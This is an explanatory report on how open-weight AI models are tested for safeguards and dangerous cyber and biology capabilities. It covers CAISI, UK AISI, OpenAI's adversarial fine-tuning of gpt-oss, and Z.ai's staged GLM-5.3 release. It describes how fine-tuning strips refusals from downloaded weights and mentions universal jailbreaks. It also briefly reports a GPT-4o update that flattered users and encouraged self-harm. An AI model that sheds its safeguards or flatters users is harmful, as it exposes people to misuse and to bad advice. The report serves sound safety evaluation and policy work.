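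Developers can also invite outsiders to test a model before its release. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the report on an open Swiss model, says that Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland and the Swiss Cyber-Defence Campus tested the model's offensive cyber capabilities, and that Spiez Laboratory, a government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical threats, had early access. The report also lists common AI risks and states for each whether the developers evaluated it fully, evaluated it partly or relied on the model's design. For privacy, they relied on filtering personal data and on a training method meant to reduce memorisation. The list makes gaps easier to find than they are in most cards for open-weight models.

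### Bare weights against a filtered service

CAISI ran its safeguard and hijacking tests on the US models with their makers' filters switched on, and on the open-weight models without any filters. This is arguably unequal, because a US company's filter may block a request that its model would have answered. The tests may therefore compare an open-weight model alone with a US model plus its filters.

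The objection is stronger because Z.ai has its own protections. Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai says it added several to GLM-5.3, including systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights, so customers of Z.ai's service may get a safer product than people who download the model. CAISI acknowledges that tests through Z.ai's API might give different results, especially for safeguards and security.

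CAISI replies that it tested each model as users would receive it. People who host GLM-5.2 themselves get the weights with no filter, while the public gets Claude and GPT-5.5 only with filters. This is a good reply if the question is how much help a malicious person can get, because that person can download the unfiltered weights instead of using Z.ai's service.

To judge which company trained its model better, a tester would have to compare the models with no filters on either side. If CAISI ran its 30 cyber requests and its biology questions on the unfiltered versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 that it used in its capability tests, the results would show how much of the US models' advantage comes from filters and how much from training.

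A company choosing a model for its own product can add a filter, so it would need a different test, one that compares GLM-5.2 plus a filter with a closed service and includes harmless requests to measure over-refusal. The Next Web mentions one such filter, Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier from Mistral that screens text and images against rules written in plain language. Mistral says Shieldstral matches models seven times its size.

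Filters don't always make a service safe, either. The non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, in the closed models Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web. But the owner of a closed service has the advantage of being able to fix such a weakness for all users at once.

### Political content

Tests of political content have to distinguish between propaganda, censorship and slant. In a propaganda test, the tester asks for harmful content, such as a false story meant to stir up hatred of a minority, and the model should refuse. In a censorship test, the tester asks a legitimate question, such as what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989, and the model fails if it refuses. A slanted model answers the question but gives a false or one-sided account, so the grader has to judge accuracy as well.

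*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* includes SocialHarmBench, a propaganda test made up of requests for harmful social and political content from 34 countries and two centuries. A model could get a perfect score by refusing every question about politics, so a high score doesn't show that the model would be useful to a historian.

CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 contains no political test. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models included one, in which those models repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models did. DeepSeek is a different company and the models tested were older, so this result is only weak evidence about GLM-5.2.

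Newer Chinese models are worth testing for this. Graham Webster of Stanford notes in The Next Web that China's AI rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic cyber or biological misuse. Chinese developers may therefore have put more work into controlling political answers than into the refusals that CAISI measured.

A careful test would pair each sensitive question about China with a similar one about another country, such as Tiananmen Square with the 1970 shooting of students at Kent State University. If a model refused 40% of the questions about China and 5% of the others, the 35-point difference would measure censorship better than the 40% alone, because some models avoid politics in general. The tester should also ask in both Chinese and English, and test both the weights and the developer's service, since a company can also filter political answers outside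 the model.

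## Dangerous capabilities and modified weights

Outside testers have mostly tested open-weight models as the developers released them. Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it, so a refusal in a test is weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get. CAISI calls its refusal results for GLM-5.2 a lower bound for this reason. It measured how easily people could misuse the model through prompts alone and did not test copies altered to stop refusing.

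### The modified-weights argument

The case for also testing altered copies rests on these claims:

1. Anyone with a model's weights can alter them.
2. An alteration can remove the model's refusals at little cost.
3. The model keeps its underlying abilities when it stops refusing.
4. The developer can't recall the weights.

If all of them are true, a test of the released model doesn't show the most harm people could do with it, and a developer who discovers the problem after release can't fix it.

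Retraining every weight of a very large model in the usual way needs roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter. For GLM-5.3 that is about 12 terabytes, the memory of more than 80 H200 chips. Other kinds of training need much less, and one person can modify the model and upload the result for everyone else. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, expects the difference in cost between customising a model and training a new one to keep growing.

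There is good evidence that refusals are easy to remove. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report making a version of gpt-oss-120b that refused almost no unsafe requests and did as well as before on general benchmarks such as GPQA. Most attackers have less skill than OpenAI, but less skilled people evidently can remove refusals too. Casper and colleagues write that people have retrained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Casper and colleagues also think that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the work tedious.

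OpenAI's study also shows that refusals can hide a model's ability. On Gryphon Free Response, a test of long written answers about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused the questions. After retraining, it scored above human experts, though part of that improvement came from new biology training rather than from removing the refusals.

Further training can add abilities that a model didn't have at release, and GLM-5.3 is probably the best example. Z.ai reports that further post-training more than doubled GLM-5.2's score on ExploitBench within two months of that model's release. CAISI's July report described GLM-5.2 correctly but couldn't have shown how much further training would improve it. Few attackers have Z.ai's staff, training tasks and computers, though a government or a rival company might.

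Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI releases to compare recalling closed and open-weight models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and restored the old one. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting companies can stop serving an open-weight model, which would cut off most casual users of a model as large as Kimi K3, but not those who have already saved a copy.

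The argument about tests is sound, but it doesn't show that any particular model is dangerous. Removing a model's refusals doesn't make it more dangerous if it contains no information useful to an attacker. The argument also applies to tests of altered models, since an attacker may train the model better than the tester did.

### Objections

One objection is that a release adds little risk when similar models are already public. OpenAI gave more weight to the comparison with public models for gpt-oss than for its earlier models, because it couldn't intervene after release. This is reasonable for a single release, since withholding a model prevents little harm if attackers can download an equally good one.

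Comparing a new model with existing open-weight models works less well for a series of releases. Suppose each new open-weight model scores 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous skills. Every developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the public has a model that scores 30 points higher. A developer can avoid this problem by also setting an absolute limit, as OpenAI did.

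Supporters of open weights also point out that closed models aren't safe either. NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that closed models can be breached or misused and may fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that openness lets more researchers find and fix weaknesses. NVIDIA has a commercial interest because it sells chips to people who run open-weight models, but CAISI's work on GLM-5.2 is a good example of the testing the paper describes. NTIA's *Public Safety* also says that users can get around the safeguards of closed models, but that a company running a service can screen what users send and fix weaknesses, while these measures don't reliably work for a model with public weights. Researchers who find a weakness in GLM-5.2 can warn people about it, but they can't repair the copies that attackers have.

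Severe harm from altered models depends on the few worst users rather than the typical one, so it can occur even if hardly anyone alters them. Casper and colleagues note that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, although most people who use image models don't make such material. Z.ai's Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 lists 410,074 downloads in a month and only three fine-tuned versions, but that count includes only versions that people uploaded and labelled, not altered copies they kept to themselves.

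Cost is a better objection, because OpenAI assumed an attacker with a seven-figure computing budget, which a small developer can't match for every release. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan and colleagues, 2026) proposes matching the burden of an evaluation to the risk it assesses. The security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, explains in a post titled *Science Policy Forum Paper* that the burden includes computing, developers' time and disruption to deployment. An evaluation that isn't suited to its purpose fails the proportionality test, however small its burden.

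Much of the testing is cheap. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of one long simulated attack by GLM-5.2 at about $46, so ten attempts would cost about $460. Repeating them with a copy that doesn't refuse would cost about the same once someone had made the copy. Only training a model in new dangerous skills needs a large budget, and developers could reserve such training for models already among the most capable.

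### OpenAI's test of an altered gpt-oss

In an adversarial fine-tuning test, the tester retrains the model as a malicious user might and measures what it can then do. Wallace and colleagues ran such a test on a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI released it. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, good training software and plenty of computing power but couldn't build such a model from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used the software OpenAI uses to train its own reasoning models.

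OpenAI tested further-trained versions of gpt-oss for two kinds of danger, biological and cybersecurity. For biology, it trained the model on relevant tasks and on using a web browser. For cybersecurity, it trained the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles from competitions, and held back the professional-level ones for the final test. It left out AI self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from dangerous in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

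The threshold was the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. In biology, a model reaches it by giving a novice meaningful help, beyond what is otherwise available, in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared the altered model with OpenAI's closed o3, in a version that doesn't refuse, and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking):

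| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | 1 point better | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding mistakes in lab protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (failed experiments) | Worse | Clearly better |
| Average of four tests by SecureBio | Similar | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing |

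SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran the last group of tests with OpenAI. The altered model fell short of human experts at debugging lab protocols, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for that. In cybersecurity it did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged well below High.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and the company released gpt-oss.

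The cyber conclusion looks fairly well supported, but the biology one was a closer call. o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so a model can be worse than o3 and still be near the threshold. By then, OpenAI had decided to treat another of its models, ChatGPT agent, as High in biology.

The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstates the danger of gpt-oss. OpenAI gave its own model extra training and a browser but didn't retrain the other three, which might have caught up with the same treatment. This bias works against OpenAI's conclusion that gpt-oss adds little risk, so the conclusion is more credible.

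#### The outside review

METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's method but didn't run the tests itself. It first saw a draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records from an altered version of o4-mini, a different model. OpenAI accepted only recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an earlier draft, but METR says its conclusions didn't change.

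METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI says it adopted nine, while METR lists eight as implemented in its table and describes another as partly addressed in its text. The changes improved the test. For example, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overstated their scores.

OpenAI only partly followed one recommendation, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. It first said that it makes a "holistic" judgement, then that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance. It didn't tell METR what those thresholds were or how it had chosen them. Readers therefore can't check the claim that the altered gpt-oss was below High, though they can check the claim that it scored below o3 on most tests.

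The test is still the most thorough that any developer of these models has published, and it produced useful evidence for a decision to release. Nobody outside OpenAI appears to have repeated it. OpenAI sensibly kept the altered weights private, but a well-funded laboratory could retrain the public ones. Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025) lists gpt-oss as having no tamper-resistant safeguards, so the case for its release depends on the model's limited abilities and wouldn't carry over to a much more capable model.

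### The safety gap in larger models

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much more dangerous models become without their safeguards. The researchers, from the non-profit Far.ai, tested Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability in biology as

E = a × c

where a is the share of hazardous-knowledge questions that the model answers correctly and c is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after the safeguards are gone minus E before.

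Suppose a small model answers 30% of the questions correctly and a large one 75%. Both comply with 20% of dangerous requests before the alteration and 95% after it. E rises from 0.06 to 0.285 for the small model, a gap of about 0.23, and from 0.15 to 0.71 for the large one, a gap of about 0.56, although their refusal training was equally good and equally easy to remove.

Dombrowski and colleagues found that the gap widens as models get larger. The formula makes this likely because larger models know more. But the gap wouldn't have widened if larger models had been much harder to alter, so the result is evidence that size alone doesn't protect a model's safeguards.

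The absolute values of E can be misleading because the knowledge test is multiple choice with four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25% right. If it also complied with every request, its E would be about 0.25 even though it couldn't help anyone. The models in the study are also much older than GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. But if the pattern still holds, a refusal test is least informative for the largest models, which people worry about most. The toolkit is public, so developers could repeat the measurement on their own models.

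### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

Filtering the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with the weights, but OpenAI got disappointing results from it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered out hazardous material and also reduced several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues then removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, which was about equally good on general tests but whose training data had not been reduced in the same way. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse in biology, but the two models scored about the same.

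This is weak evidence against filtering in general. Half the data remained, and a model may need to see a fact only a few times to learn it. The two models also differ in other ways, so a better experiment would train the same model twice, once with the filter and once without. Wallace and colleagues conclude that if the missing biology text made so little difference, an attacker may not gain much by putting it back.

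Filtering worked better in other studies that Casper and colleagues cite. They think it works best for removing a whole field of science or engineering, and less well for a narrow topic or a tendency such as rudeness. Filtering would be hard to apply to cybersecurity, because much of the material that teaches a model to attack software also teaches it to defend software. Casper and colleagues also ask whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge from harmless facts that a filter lets through. Similarly, an agent with a browser can look up some of what it never learned.

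### How capable the models are at hacking

Independent evidence on dangerous capabilities is strongest for cybersecurity. UK AISI gave GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. It also tested the models on simulated networks called cyber ranges. The main range, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and a 32-step path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

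| Model | Short tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Claude Opus 4.6, 4 months older | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, just under 7 months older |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

UK AISI concludes that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind leading closed models in cybersecurity. In its unpublished tests of models from January to September 2025, the gap was six to ten months. The four-month estimate comes from short tasks, which UK AISI considers better evidence because it has many more of them than cyber ranges. The result for GLM-5.2 holds at all four levels of difficulty, although the expert level has only eight tasks.

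The range of four to seven months applies to GLM-5.2 but not to DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on the network attack than a model that was seven months older and wasn't the best of its time. UK AISI also warns that the estimate doesn't predict when open-weight models will match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which made unusually large advances in April 2026.

Two other testers reached similar conclusions about GLM-5.2. CAISI also found its cyber skills close to those of Opus 4.6. Irregular put it in roughly the same range as GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but found it less reliable. In Irregular's set of short tasks, GLM-5.2 solved three that required exploiting a target in several steps and changing approach after a failure. It solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios and none of the open-ended research tasks on real software. It often completed the early steps of an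 attack but failed to build on them. The three closed models did better on the multi-stage scenarios.

GLM-5.2's weakness at long attacks seems real, since it appears in both UK AISI's and Irregular's results. UK AISI can't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. Irregular thinks the main problem is carrying out long plans. If Irregular is right, better general training for agents could make a model more dangerous even without new training in hacking.

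#### Kimi K3 on a simulated network

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together on The Last Ones and on ExploitBench:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Full completions in 10 attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 |
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench tasks with arbitrary code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

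Arbitrary code execution, the most severe outcome in the test, lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, so it was far behind the best US models at writing exploits. On the network, its average of 17 steps includes its one complete attack, so the other nine attempts must have averaged about 15.

One success in ten attempts is consistent with true completion rates from under 1% to about 45%. But even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, 22 attempts would give a 90% chance of at least one success.

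The Last Ones simulation is easier than an attack on a well-defended company. It has no defenders or security software, and it doesn't penalise actions that would set off an alarm, whereas failed attempts on a real network might alert someone. Its designers also included a path to the goal, and the attacker starts with access to the network. UK AISI and CAISI conclude only that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks when someone directs it to and gives it access.

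The tests may also understate the danger in other ways. UK AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and it capped each attempt at 100 million tokens. A criminal could also help the model when it gets stuck on a step.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work, and refusals barely affected UK AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, so removing refusals would have changed these results very little. The main untested risk in cybersecurity is that someone trains an open-weight model to be better at attacks.

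#### Biology

These studies of GLM-5.2, V4 Pro and Kimi K3 contain no comparable measurement of biological capability. UK AISI's study and the joint assessment cover only cybersecurity, and UK AISI says readers can't infer other capabilities from its results. CAISI's biology questions tested whether GLM-5.2 would refuse to answer, not whether its answers were accurate.

SecureBio's tests of the altered gpt-oss are the most similar to the cyber evaluations, because they measure skill and an outside body took part. They are automated, so they could be repeated cheaply on newer models. They would still leave out physical laboratory work, because biology has no equivalent of a simulated network in which to test it.

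### RAND's proposed standard

Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that developers' evaluation practices suit closed models and miss the particular risks of open weights. The paper, which the research institute RAND published in May, proposes "proportional evaluation" and reviews 37 families of open-weight models released from 2025 through April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's criteria (PE1 to PE4), and most met none.

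RAND's summary of the paper doesn't define the four criteria or name the model family that met them. gpt-oss is a plausible candidate because its developer tested an altered version, but this is a guess.

The count is good evidence that few developers follow the practices RAND recommends, since at least 19 of the 37 families met none of the criteria. It is weaker evidence about how dangerous the models are. A family of small models that trails existing open-weight models by a year hardly needs a million-dollar fine-tuning test, and a proportional standard should require less of its developer. A single pass mark also does not distinguish a developer that meets three criteria from one that meets none. The review ends before the releases of GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, for which the question of danger is most urgent.

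Government review may not fill the gap either. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (August 2026) writes that the US government's voluntary safety review programme apparently excludes open-weight models, though he acknowledges that little is known about the programme. CAISI has tested such models anyway, but it published its report on GLM-5.2 three weeks after the weights were released.

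### GLM-5.3's staged release

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, offering the model as a service but holding back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that Z.ai said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it needed time to test and strengthen the controls. Z.ai restricted sensitive exploit features to selected security partners. According to eWeek, Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly delayed an open release for safety before.

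IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026) reports that Z.ai released the weights on 28 August, after what the company described as two weeks of safety evaluation and hardening. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that vetted security partners took part in the evaluation. Neither article names the partners or says what they tested.

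The model card contains no results from those two weeks. Its main cyber scores are the ones Z.ai had already announced on 14 August. Z.ai does not state in the card what result would have made it keep the weights private, and it reports no test of an altered copy. Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the evaluation was careful.

The planned delay was also short. OpenAI allowed 14 business days just for changes that reviewers suggested to its test of gpt-oss, while Z.ai had about ten for its whole evaluation. Two weeks is enough time to run existing benchmarks on a model and on a copy that doesn't refuse requests, but probably not enough to train the model for attacks, have outsiders check the method and act on their findings.

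#### How dangerous is it?

Z.ai describes GLM-5.3's cyber capability as "emergent", but Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to DeepLearning.AI, Z.ai intended to improve the model's search for flaws and was surprised by how much better it also became at exploiting them. A developer that trains a model to find weaknesses should expect some improvement at exploiting them, so the result is less surprising than "emergent" suggests.

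GLM-5.3's reported score of 54.4 on ExploitBench is close to the 57.2 that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, one of the two closed models whose advances in April worried UK AISI. This would put GLM-5.3 about four months behind Mythos Preview on this test. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Z.ai counted anything the model achieved in any of three sets of runs, which tends to raise a score. ExploitBench also covers flaws in only one program, so similar scores don't show that the two models are equally good at hacking.

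OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to GLM-5.3 by warning that open-weight models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article suggests that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing Kimi K3, which never achieved arbitrary code execution in the joint test. Brockman does work for a competitor, but K3's result is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, because K3 scored only 32.2 on ExploitBench in Z.ai's own table, far below GLM-5.3. Testing GLM-5.3 on The Last Ones would be much more informative, especially since its predecessor failed mainly at long attacks and Z.ai has since trained GLM-5.3 for long tasks. Neither CAISI nor UK AISI appears to have published a test of GLM-5.3. Anthropic, another competitor, published its tests in September, when the weights were already public.

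#### What the delay could achieve

Defenders could use the two weeks to find and repair flaws before attackers had the model. Z.ai says its models have found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, and it offers to scan other projects. These repairs are probably the most valuable part of the staged release, because they still protect users if someone modifies the weights. But two weeks is a short time for maintainers to check each report, write a fix and get users to install it.

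The hardening is less durable because people can undo any refusal training in a downloaded copy, and the restrictions on Z.ai's service don't apply to it. Z.ai acknowledged in its announcement that it wouldn't be able to control how people modify or use the model. The licence requires some large hosting companies to undergo a security review, but this doesn't stop criminals from misusing private copies.

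A delay in releasing weights protects the public most if the developer is willing to extend it. Z.ai announced the length of GLM-5.3's delay before the evaluation was finished, and released the weights on schedule. It has set no date for GLM-5.4's weights, which gives it more room to act on a bad result. Outsiders will be able to judge its release decision only if Z.ai publishes what it tested, including any modified copies of the model, and what result would have stopped the release.
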